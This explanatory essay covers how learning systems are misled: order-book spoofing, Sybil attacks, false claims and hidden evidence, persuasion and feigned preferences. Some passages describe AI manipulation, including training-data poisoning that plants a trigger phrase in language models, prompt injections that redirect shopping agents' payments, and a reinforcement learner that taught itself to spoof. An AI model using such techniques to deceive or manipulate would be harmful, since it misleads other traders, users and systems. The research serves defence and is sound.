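Manheim distinguishes false evidence from steering using two versions of "momentum ignition", a trick for starting a price movement that others will join. In one, a trader buys, the price rises, other traders expect it to keep rising, and the first trader sells to them. Manheim counts this as adversarial optimisation, because the price really changed and the victims misread the change. In the other, the trader posts buy orders and cancels them before anyone can sell to her. She bought nothing, so the demand that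 others saw was false.

The distinction is hard to apply because any posted order is a binding offer while it stands, and most honest orders are cancelled too. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that traders on the American exchange Nasdaq cancel 95% of such orders, typically within a second. US law therefore defines spoofing by intent, as posting an order that the trader already plans to cancel before anyone accepts it.

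Trading programs may not have intentions, so a more useful test is whether the trader would still post the order if someone were certain to accept it. A spoofer would not, because the order only helps her if nobody trades with it, whereas a trader who drives the price up with real purchases has already accepted the cost of trading. Spoofing is also cheaper than making real purchases, which lose money if other traders don't follow.

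### How a spoof works

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a list of unfilled offers to buy or sell. Each limit order specifies a number of shares and the worst price the trader will accept. The following example is based on one in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020).

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
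|---|---|---|
| 12 | | 1 |
| 11 | | 1 |
| 10 | | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | |
| 8 | 1 | |
| 7 | 1 | |

Nobody will pay more than 9 or sell for less than 10, so no trade takes place. A newcomer who wants two shares at once pays 10 for the first and 11 for the second, or 21 in total.

Other traders use the book to judge supply and demand. Suppose the chance that all prices rise by 1 in the next moment equals the wanted shares as a fraction of all shares listed, and that prices otherwise fall by 1. With three wanted and three offered, the newcomer who waits will pay 23 or 19 with equal probability, which still averages 21. A spoofer can improve these odds:

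1. She posts an order to sell one share at 11, behind the real offer at 10. The book now shows three shares wanted and four offered, so the chance of a rise drops from 1/2 to 3/7.
2. Prices are now more likely to fall than rise, and two shares will cost her 20.71 on average.
3. After prices have moved, she buys her two shares and cancels the order to sell.

She risks a large buyer reaching her fake order first. She would then have sold a share she needs, and replacing it would cost her 1 more than she got for it. If that happens 10% of the time, her average saving shrinks from 0.29 to 0.19. The spoof pays as long as the risk is below about 29%.

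In Tao and colleagues' full model, spoofing is more likely to be profitable when prices react strongly to the order book, when the spoofer wants many shares relative to the number on offer, and when supply and demand start out roughly balanced.

### Traders who learn from the book

Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that beat KataGo, simulated markets with 28 or 65 traders. Each trader had a noisy estimate of a share's eventual value and private reasons to buy or sell. Some ignored the order book. The others, the learners, used recent successful and failed orders to estimate the chance of trading at each price.

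To judge a bid, a learner counts the evidence for it (offers to sell and accepted bids at that price or lower) and the evidence against it (failed bids at that price or higher). Suppose a buyer who values a share at 110 is choosing between bidding 97 and 99. At 97, the count is 12 for and 8 against, a 60% chance of success, so the expected gain is 13 × 0.6 = 7.8. At 99, the count is 14 for and 6 against, a 70% chance, so the expected gain is 11 × 0.7 = 7.7, and the buyer bids 97 instead.

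Now a spoofer posts a large order to buy at 97, just behind a real bid at 98, and nobody fills it. If this adds 20 failed bids to the count, the buyer's estimated chance of success at 97 falls to 12 in 40 and the expected gain to 3.9. The estimate for 99 stays the same, so the buyer bids 99.

Wang and colleagues simulated a spoofer that kept a buy order for 200 shares just below the best real bid, in order books that normally held about 12 or 30 shares on each side. The spoofer could react instantly, so its fake orders never traded. Prices rose in every market where they tried this, and rose further with 28 traders than with 65. When most traders were learners, they kept confirming each other's inflated prices, but the effect faded when most traders ignored the book.

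| | 28 traders | 65 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Change in learners' total gains | −184 | −238 |
| Change in other traders' total gains | +19 | +40 |
| Largest possible gains from trade | 18,389 | 43,526 |

The traders together lost just under 1% of the possible gains in the smaller market and about 0.5% in the larger one. Spoofing also added little to the spoofer's profit. In a separate test with 28 traders, an agent that bought one share and sold it later made an average profit of 206.1 if it spoofed in between and 201.8 if it just waited. An agent that traded more shares might have earned more.

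Wang and colleagues then let the traders choose among eleven strategies, four of which learned from the order book, and looked for equilibria. With a spoofer present, fewer traders chose to learn, but in most markets some still did. Markets with learners also tended to produce larger total gains than markets without them. Continuing to learn from the book is therefore a reasonable choice for these traders, at least among the strategies on offer, because they gain more from the information than they lose to spoofing.

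### A learner that discovers spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) simulated a larger market with 500 traders who bid at random around a private valuation, 500 who traded when the price strayed from their valuation, and 10 fast traders who predicted price movements from the order book. Byrd added one more trader and compared three versions of it: an honest strategy, a hand-written spoofer, and a Q-learning program rewarded only for profit.

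| Average daily profit per trader ($) | Honest strategy | Hand-written spoofer | Q-learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added trader | 517 | 88,985 | 120,997 |
| Nine order-book traders | −1,654 | −267,769 | −546,697 |
| Fastest order-book trader | 1,985 | −15,494 | −101,012 |
| 500 valuation traders | −30 | 1,011 | 2,068 |
| 500 random traders | 55 | 3,661 | 7,732 |

Only the traders who read the order book suffered. Together they lost about $2.4 million a day when the hand-written spoofer was active, and the spoofer kept less than 4% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the thousand bystanders, who may have profited from trading with misled traders at good prices. Byrd suggests instead that the bystanders gained because the order-book traders could no longer exploit them, but this is less likely because nine of the ten order-book traders were losing money even without a spoofer.

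The Q-learning program learned to spoof without being prompted. It beat the hand-written spoofer at four of the six order sizes Byrd tried, and the table shows its best result. A detector trained to recognise spoofing gave its behaviour an average score of 0.755 out of 1. A version that could only buy, sell or wait earned about $400 a day and scored zero on the detector.

However, Byrd's design made the discovery easy. The program had only six actions, including posting an order below the market price, moving it and cancelling it, and Byrd set the order's size. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) argues more generally that learning algorithms can come to manipulate an order book unintentionally, and finds that conditions on Nasdaq favour this. Language models may be less likely to spoof. In 1,680 simulated sessions in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues,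 2026), two Claude models given ordinary trading tasks sometimes traded with themselves by accident but never set off a spoofing alert.

### Measuring how spoofable a market is

The risk of spoofing varies between markets. Fabre and Challet estimated it for Bitcoin and Ether on the exchange Coinbase in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025). They trained a neural network to predict the price change in the second after each new order, based on recent trading, the order's size and its distance from the current price. They then calculated how much a spoofer could expect to gain by placing each order. Over four days of trading, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market.

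This figure measures the opportunity to spoof, not how many of those traders were spoofing, since an honest order of the same size in the same place would move the price just as much. Fabre and Challet also found that an order's distance from the current price matters a great deal. Detectors that monitor only the best bid and offer can miss spoofers, who usually post further away so that nobody trades with them.

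In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and less harmful in highly liquid markets, where there are many orders to trade with. This fits the smaller price rises that Wang and colleagues saw with 65 traders.

### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur of Microsoft Research described in 2002, one party poses as many separate participants. A network can require each newcomer to pass a test that uses up resources, such as solving a computational puzzle, but a party with ten times the usual computing power can pass it ten times. Douceur concluded that preventing such attacks requires either a central authority that vouches for identities or conditions that large networks rarely meet, such as everyone having similar resources and taking the test at the same time.

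In early 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of himself pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand phones through the city. All of them were running Google Maps, which uses the movements of phones to estimate traffic. The map showed a traffic jam on streets that were almost empty. The phones really were moving through those streets at walking pace, but Google's software treated them as slow vehicles.

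Suppose a traffic program averages the speeds it receives from a road where ten cars are driving at 50 km/h. One phone moving at 5 km/h lowers the average to 46, while 99 such phones lower it to 9. Using the median would keep the estimate at 50 with one slow phone, but 99 would still lower it to 5 because they are the majority.

Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as several, undermine cross-checking, which is how the Claude models in Anthropic's experiment caught a lying scout. If one liar had controlled three of the four scouts, the honest one would have looked like the liar. In auctions, a bidder can similarly bid under several names.

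### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting false or misleading examples in the data a model will learn from. The damage depends partly on how the learner picks its examples. In active learning, a program selects the examples it estimates will be most useful, often those where its predictions are least certain. Manheim points out that an opponent can create sources that look especially useful to such a program, and calls this active input spoofing.

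Suppose 50 of 10,000 reviews are fake. A program that reads 100 at random will see an average of 0.5 fakes, but one that picks the 100 most informative-looking reviews may read all 50, making half its evidence fake. An assistant that searches the web has the same weakness, because it chooses which pages to open by their titles and summaries, which the pages' owners can write.

An attacker can change how a language model behaves by planting a small number of documents in its training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.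 With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Because the attack needed a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the text, models did not become harder to poison as their training data grew. But the researchers chose a simple behaviour that does little harm, and the largest model they tested was small compared with leading ones. Teaching a model something subtler, such as bad advice on one topic, may take more documents, and developers may filter some of them out.

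### Shopping agents and false claims

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models handle false claims when spending money. In this simulation, built at Microsoft, some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The shopping agent searches for businesses, questions them and pays one. The order is worth something to the customer only if it meets all of their requirements, such as a particular dish and live music.

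In the experiments, a business added false claims to its description. It invented credentials such as a Michelin listing, made up reviews and customer numbers, or warned of food poisoning at nearby competitors. It also tried two prompt injections. One was a plain instruction to choose that business, and the other combined instructions with false claims that its rivals had closed or were under investigation for fraud.

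| Shopping agent | False credentials, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version had some effect |
| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the liar | Often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Clear increase, especially from credentials and reviews | Often took all payments |
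| Qwen3-4b | Clear increase, especially from credentials and reviews | Often took all payments |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, completed too few purchases to be informative. The results for GPT-4.1 are from the paper. A caption in Microsoft's summary of the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini, but the caption's chart shows GPT-4o, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

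The models seldom compared a lying business's claims with a competitor's, because they all chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases. The agents also did not learn from earlier purchases, so a business that had cheated one customer could cheat the next in the same way.

Apparently nobody has repeated this experiment with newer models, but some of the same researchers have run a simpler one. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a seller values its ten coffee beans at $4 each, and a buyer with $30 values them at $8 each. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of a GPT-5 model, the final price was always between $4 and $8. The researchers then gave the buyer tactics from a pool of about 30,000, which a language model had generated from Wikipedia articles. Some buyers cited an invented treaty that capped the price at $2 a bean, or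 said their payment software could not process a higher price. The seller sometimes agreed to sell at a loss.

Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training covers tricks that work on people but leaves models vulnerable to claims that few people would believe. If so, a model's resistance to fake awards is weak evidence that it will resist other lies. The behavior of newer models also suggests this, since Claude Opus 4.8 sent far more money to fraudulent wholesalers than its predecessor did.

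The coffee seller could have avoided every loss by refusing any price below $4. This rule guarantees the seller at least what it would get by walking away, and it doesn't need to work out whether a treaty exists. Shopping agents can set a maximum price in the same way, but they still have to rely on what others report to judge whether the food is any good.

### When to ignore a source

Suppose a shopper gains 10 from a good product and loses 10 from a bad one, and half of all products are good. Buying without information gains nothing on average. If reviews are always right, buying only what they praise gains an average of 5 for each product considered. If sellers then fake praise for 40% of the bad products, the average drops to 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 3. The fakes reduce the shopper's gain by 2, but ignoring reviews would reduce it by 5. The shopper therefore has good reason to keep reading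 them, which keeps faking them profitable. The learners in Wang and colleagues' market stayed for the same reason.

An exchange can try to hide only the information that spoofers need. Wang and colleagues tested a market that concealed the best one, two or four price levels on each side of the book, so that spoofers had to post visible orders further from the current price. Spoofing became less common in most cases and sometimes stopped altogether. Hiding one or two levels left traders better off overall when the share's underlying value was fairly stable, but hiding even one left them worse off when that value changed quickly. In 2002, the Korea Exchange stopped publishing the total volume of orders on each side to try to prevent spoofing, but it began showing more individual price levels at the same time.

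Learners can also protect themselves by ignoring some of the orders in the order book. Wang and colleagues found that spoof orders were most profitable just behind the best bid, where learners could infer little from genuine orders that the best prices didn't already show. Learners who ignored that price level did almost as well as before in markets without spoofing and much better in markets with it. A spoofer could respond by placing orders further from the best bid, but would earn less. When traders could choose which level to ignore, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains.

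Traders can ignore the place where false orders cluster because the true orders there are not very informative. Fake reviews, by contrast, are mixed in with genuine ones, so a shopper who ignores the list also loses the genuine reviews.

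## Hidden evidence (input filtering)

Input filtering means withholding true evidence so that what a learner sees is unrepresentative. Manheim gives the examples of traders making deals in dark pools, which are private venues that keep orders out of public view, and sellers discouraging dissatisfied customers from posting reviews.

Suppose a product has ten reviews, six good and four bad. If the seller hides three of the bad ones, the share of good reviews rises from 60% to 86%. The remaining seven are genuine, so software that looks for fakes finds nothing. A reader who knows that ten reviews exist and assumes the missing three are bad calculates the correct share, 60%.

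True evidence can also mislead language models. *MisleadQA* (2026) added a passage of context to questions that six models had answered correctly without one. A true passage that did not apply to the question led the models to a particular wrong answer 29% of the time, and a false passage did so 75% of the time. One model accounts for much of the 29%, and the other five averaged 21%.

### Why hiding bad news should fail

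In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that rational receivers can force a sender to disclose everything. Jin, Luca and Martin turned the argument into a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more when the guess is closer to the number, and the sender earns more when the guess is higher.

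If all senders stayed silent, the receiver would guess the average, 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing their number. That leaves 1, 2 and 3 among the silent, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 show theirs too. The average then drops to 1.5, and senders with a 2 follow. After this process, which economists call unravelling, only senders with a 1 have no reason to show their number, so a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

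The argument assumes that the receiver can verify what the sender shows, knows that the sender has something to show, and draws the right conclusion from silence. It also assumes that the act of disclosing puts no burden on the sender.

Filtered evidence is true and can usually be verified, but the sender may have no way to prove that it is complete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies senders, such as hedge funds, that can cut off the start of their record. A fund with five years of returns, the first two of them bad, can present itself as a three-year-old fund.

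A small disclosure cost doesn't necessarily stop unravelling. If showing a number costs 0.5, a sender with a 2 is left with 1.5, which is still better than the 1 it would get by staying silent. If showing it costs 1.2, the sender is left with 0.8 and prefers silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states that, in general, full disclosure fails only if disclosing would leave some sender worse off than being taken for the worst type. When the lowest types are almost equally bad, a tiny cost is enough to prevent full disclosure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) gives the example of information that loses value with age. The difference in value between old and slightly older information shrinks towards zero, so any positive cost keeps the holders of stale information silent.

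### When the receiver does not know what exists

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling also stops if the sender might have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the senders in the number game never learn their number. A silent sender may then be uninformed, in which case the average number is 3, or may be hiding a low number. If senders with a 1 or a 2 hide it, the average among all silent senders is 2.57. When the receiver guesses 2.57 for silent senders, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it and a sender with a 3 does not, so the pattern is stable. Even a receiver who reasons perfectly therefore overestimates every sender who hides a number.

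*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how language-model agents cope with missing records. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match. The researchers varied what the agent's search returned and counted how often it went ahead without asking. Nobody was trying to deceive the agents, but a manipulator who controlled the search could hide the second record in the same way.

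| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record when the search counted it, but acted as if it did not exist when they saw no sign of it. Better reasoning would not help in the latter case. Zhao and colleagues proved that if every lookup gives the same results whether one record exists or two, any agent is equally likely to act in both cases before it asks the user.

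The earlier agents had a different problem when the search gave a count of records. Most could report the count when asked, yet many acted on the only record they could see. More reasoning did help. gpt-oss-120b opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low reasoning effort and in over 90% at high effort, after which it acted in fewer than 5%.

### How people and models interpret silence

Jin and colleagues had 324 people play the number game for 45 rounds. Senders showed a 4 or a 5 about 95% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11%. These rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged roughly 1.7. Receivers who got no feedback guessed about 2.25 after silence, so senders gained by hiding a 2. Many people who hid low numbers as senders were still too trusting as receivers.

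Play did reach the unravelling outcome when players learned the true number after every round. Showing players the overall disclosure rates near the end of the session was not enough. Buyers of houses or cars seldom get the first kind of feedback, and a diner can't easily check a restaurant's hygiene after a meal. Jin and colleagues note that most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it.

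A learning algorithm can acquire the same suspicion without any theory of the sender, but it has to record silence as an observation and later find out what was hidden. If it drops the silent rounds from its data, then under full unravelling it sees only the numbers 2 to 5 and expects a silent sender to have 3.5, when the sender actually has a 1. A manipulator can prevent this learning by hiding the outcomes as well as the evidence.

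Language models have trouble noticing omissions even when they have the full evidence. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied models that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each test paired a correct note with a copy containing one error, and the model scored both. Models rated the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. In a separate study, physician reviewers caught omissions about as often as other errors.

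Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the model with no text to check. They cite similar results from *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which models saw an original and an edited document side by side. The models were good at finding insertions, but their scores were an average of 56.9% lower on deletions.

### Choosing what evidence to produce

A sender who must disclose every result can still decide which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report whatever he finds.

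With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best choice is a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, because a defendant with this result is exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent.

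She knows how the test works and updates her beliefs correctly, but the evidence doesn't make her decisions more accurate. She decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. Unravelling can't help her either, because the prosecutor isn't hiding any results, and the evidence that would separate the innocent from the guilty was never produced.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume a judge who reasons by Bayes's rule, so the order of the evidence makes no difference. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that language models' conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. A sender facing a language model judge can therefore gain by ordering the evidence as well as by selecting it.

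### Persuading a learner

The judge needs to know how common guilt is and how the prosecutor designed the test. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, replace her with a learner that knows neither. It sees a signal, acts, and learns from its payoffs which action suits which signal. Against any such learner with low regret for each signal, the sender can get close to the persuasion value, the best result possible against a Bayesian who knows both facts (60% convictions in the prosecutor's case). The sender doesn't have to commit in advance, because the learner learns what the signals mean if the sender uses them consistently.

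If the learner is mean-based, that is, if it nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, the sender can sometimes do much better. In an example adapted from Lin and Chen, an adviser knows each day whether a share will rise or fall and shows an investor a red or a green light. Rises and falls are equally likely. The adviser's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Sell | Buy | Stay out |
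|---|---|---|---|
| **Share falls** | 0, 0.1 | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Share rises** | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adviser wants the investor to stay out on days when the share rises. No fixed use of the lights earns her more than 0, because an investor who thinks a rise is more likely than a fall will buy. Over 1,000 days, however, she can change what the lights mean:

- For 500 days she shows red before a fall and green before a rise. The investor learns to sell on red and buy on green. By the end, selling on red has a total of 25, staying out has 0, and buying has −250.
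- For the next 500 days she swaps the colours. Red now comes before a rise, so selling on red loses its lead after 25 red days. Buying on red needs all 250 red days to recover its earlier losses, so the investor stays out on the other 225, and the adviser earns 450.
- On green, buying starts the second half with a total of 250. The investor keeps buying and loses all of it.

The investor finishes with 0, although he would have earned 550 if the signals had been honest throughout. He has no regret for either colour, because no single response to red or to green would have earned him more than 0. Yet buying on the red days when he stayed out would have earned him 225. Deng and colleagues exploited the same weakness with Top and Bottom.

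Lin and Chen proved that a sender can't gain more than the persuasion value from a learner who has low swap regret for each signal, even if she knows the learner's algorithm. Running a separate algorithm for each signal is enough because only the sender has private information. It wasn't enough in the Bayesian games of Mansour and colleagues, where the learner had private information too. The sender can still gain the persuasion value itself, so a judge with low swap regret can still convict 60 defendants out of 100.

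Testing the sender's accuracy doesn't lower that figure. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, studied a receiver who trusts a sender as long as her forecasts pass a calibration test. If the penalty for failing is large enough, a sender who knows the true odds gets exactly the persuasion value. The prosecutor would pass by forecasting a 50% chance of guilt for 60 defendants and a 0% chance for the other 40.

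Jain and Perchet apply this to a financial website whose users stay longer when its forecasts are vague. In their example, the true chance of a good day in the market is either 5% or 95%, and the site knows which. Its best policy is to announce 15% or 85%. On one day in nine it announces the wrong one of the two, so that good days follow the 85% forecast exactly 85% of the time. A user who checks the record finds no error, because calibration does not measure how much information the forecaster withheld.

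### Registers, random samples and suspicion

To notice that evidence is being hidden, learners need to know what evidence should exist. This is the knowledge they most often lack, and a register can supply it. Clinical trial registers, for example, record each trial before it starts, so readers can see when its results never appear. Someone other than the sender has to keep the register, and it has to cover the right things. A register that counts product reviews can reveal that some were deleted, but it also has to count purchases to reveal that unhappy customers never wrote any.

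How a learner uses the register also matters. Among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on a single record, 65% of runs ended in action when the search counted a second record, compared with 24% when it listed both. Fox and colleagues similarly improved the checking of clinical notes by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Their best version flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. Rewording the question or taking votes among several answers had not detected omissions well enough to be usable.

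With a register, a learner can also choose its own sample. If a reader asks to see three of the ten reviews at random, there is a 71% chance that they include at least one of the three hidden ones. If the reader asks for five, the chance is 92%. The choice has to be random so that the seller can't influence it. Asking randomly chosen buyers for their opinion also reaches people whom the seller discouraged from writing a review.

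Sometimes the learner can itself narrow the search. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a customer-service test. When the search returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a search that also required a matching street, the agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode. This works only if the customer knows the street and gives it truthfully.

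Without a register or a sample, the learner can still treat missing information as evidence. Suppose half of all sellers are good, and 80% of the good ones but only 10% of the bad ones publish an inspection report. A seller without a report then has an 18% chance of being good. The learner needs to know these rates, which again requires finding out whether some of the sellers without reports are good.

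Suspicion also causes errors when nobody has hidden anything. In the reservation tests, the newest models acted in fewer than 15% of runs when given a note that other records might match, even if there was only one record. A reader who assumes the worst about three missing reviews won't overrate the product, but will underrate it if a technical fault removed the reviews at random.

This kind of suspicion works only if the learner knows which way the sender wants to push its beliefs. A seller always wants to look better, so missing reviews are probably bad. But a trader using a dark pool may be buying or selling, so other traders who suspect a large hidden deal can't tell whether to expect the price to rise or fall.

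## Misrepresented preferences in bargaining and security games

A learner has to know what another agent wants in order to tell how that agent might mislead it. It usually infers this from the agent's behavior, but an agent can act for a long time as if it wanted something else. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, cite evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy for the under-employed. Their short hours were real, unlike an invented review, but anyone who inferred from those hours that they couldn't find more work would have been wrong.

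In this kind of manipulation, unlike in steering, the learner estimates what its opponent wants and plays the strategy that would be best if the estimate were right. The learner also commits to its strategy first and the manipulator responds, which reverses their roles in steering.

### One guard and two targets

The Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard have used models called security games to schedule their patrols. In a security game, a defender decides how often to protect each target, and an attacker observes those frequencies and picks a target. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

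| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Guard at B** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the defender knows these payoffs, she guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Attacking A then earns the attacker 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 on average, and attacking B earns him 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. She wants him to choose A, where the guard usually is, and can make A the better target for him by guarding it very slightly less. She then loses 1/4 on average.

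A defender who doesn't know an attacker's payoffs can try different schedules and watch which target he attacks. Suppose she guards target A 60% of the time and target B 40%. The attacker's expected payoff is 1.2 from attacking A and 0.6 from attacking B, so he would choose A if he were acting honestly. An attacker who valued both targets at 1 would choose B. If the real attacker also chooses B, he gives up 0.6 in expected payoff that round, and the defender starts to underestimate how much he values A.

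If he keeps this up, she concludes that he values both targets equally and guards each half the time. He then attacks A and earns 1/2 × 3 = 3/2, twice what he earned by being honest, while her average loss doubles to 1/2. Attacking A doesn't reveal his lie, because an attacker who valued both targets equally would be just as willing to attack A as B. The lie earns him an extra 0.75 in every round from then on, so one round is enough to recover the 0.6.

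Guarding each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy. She could have worked it out without knowing anything about the attacker, so she has learned nothing useful. Gan and colleagues proved that in every security game of this kind, it is optimal for the attacker to feign preferences that lead the defender to her maximin strategy. In the example, the defender never accepts an expected loss above 1/2, whatever she believes about the attacker, because her maximin strategy guarantees that she loses no more than that. She therefore guards A at least half the time if she expects an attack there, and the attacker can get at most 3/2.

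Outside security games, a lie can leave the learner better off than that. In Conitzer's game, the row player commits to D just over half the time, which gives her about 2.5 and the column player about 0.5. Suppose he consistently answers R only when she plays D at least 99% of the time, as if playing R against U were very bad for him. Her best commitment is then to play D 99% of the time, which gives her 2.01 and him 0.99. The learner still gets about twice her maximin payoff of 1. The column player would have done badly without feigning a preference, so deception can also be a defence.

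*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that the leader's maximin payoff remains important in general games. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) proves a precise version of this for games in which the players move in turn. If the leader commits without randomising, the follower can lie about his payoffs to bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff. The follower can compute his best lie quickly, whereas finding the best sequence of moves against a no-regret learner can be intractable.

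### Committing to a policy

The defender loses because she always plays optimally against the preferences she has inferred. She can instead commit in advance to a policy for how she will play against each set of preferences she might infer. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies such policies in general games, and Gan and colleagues apply them to security.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker values A at either 3 or 1, and B at 1 in both cases. If he behaves as if A were worth 3, she guards A 75% of the time and B 25%, as before. If he behaves as if they were worth the same, she guards A 50% of the time but B only 49%. An attacker who really valued them equally would then attack B, so one who values A at 3 but pretends otherwise must also attack B, which earns him 0.51. He would earn 0.75 by being honest, so he stops pretending. An attacker who does value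 both equally has no reason to lie either, since acting as if A were worth 3 would earn him only 0.25. With this policy, the defender does 0.01 worse against the attacker who values both equally and 0.25 better against the one who values A at 3.

The defender has to use the lower coverage only in the suspicious case. If she reduced her coverage of B by one percentage point whatever she inferred, an honest attacker who valued A at 3 would face coverage of 75% on A and 24% on B. He would attack B, and her average loss would rise to 0.76, which is worse than being deceived.

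For a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the defender's best policy, and that policy makes honesty optimal for every type. They score a policy by dividing the defender's payoff by what she would get if the attacker were honest, and taking the lowest result across the types. In randomly generated games, when the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, the best policy did much better than ignoring deception, and sometimes recovered nearly everything she would have got from an honest attacker. When the list had no such attacker, she lost very little by ignoring deception. A defender can seldom rule such an attacker out, because many attackers want exactly what she is trying to prevent.

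When she has no list, she can add some uncertainty. If an attacker seems indifferent between several targets, which one she tips him towards matters to him only if he is pretending. In the guard example, tipping a seemingly indifferent attacker towards A or B at random reduces the payoff from feigning equal values from 1.5 to 1. That is still more than the 0.75 he gets from honesty, so this heuristic reduces the incentive to lie without removing it. In general games, even finding the best policy for a finite list is NP-hard, and *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) describes the problem as very challenging when the follower can feign any payoffs.

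### What it costs to pretend

Araldo and colleagues object that models like this make lying too easy, because the leader accepts the preferences the follower reports. They study a regulator who pays people to travel sustainably and offers more to those who seem to need more persuasion. The regulator infers each person's preferences from their past trips, so a liar has to keep making trips they would rather not make.

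Suppose a keen cyclist values cycling over driving by £1 a trip and cycles nine times out of ten. The regulator pays keen cyclists nothing but offers drivers £0.90 for each trip they make by bike. To pass as a driver who has been persuaded to cycle sometimes, the cyclist must cut back to four trips in ten. Averaged over all trips, the pretence earns £0.36 per trip in payments but costs £0.50 in lost rides, so the cyclist is worse off. The attacker in the guard example faced no such loss once the defender had settled on a schedule, because attacking his favourite target was consistent with the preferences he feigned.

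Araldo and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a liar can gain in round t:

Gain ≤ R × √((t − 1) × D / 2)

R is the difference in the liar's payoff between the highest and lowest incentives, and D measures how different the true and feigned preferences look in a single choice. In the first round the limit is zero, because the regulator has seen no choices yet. If D is 0.01 and pretending loses the liar at least a fifth of R per round, the liar cannot gain from lying in any of the first eight rounds. A smaller D extends that period, so a regulator who finds it hard to tell people apart is less accurate but harder to exploit.

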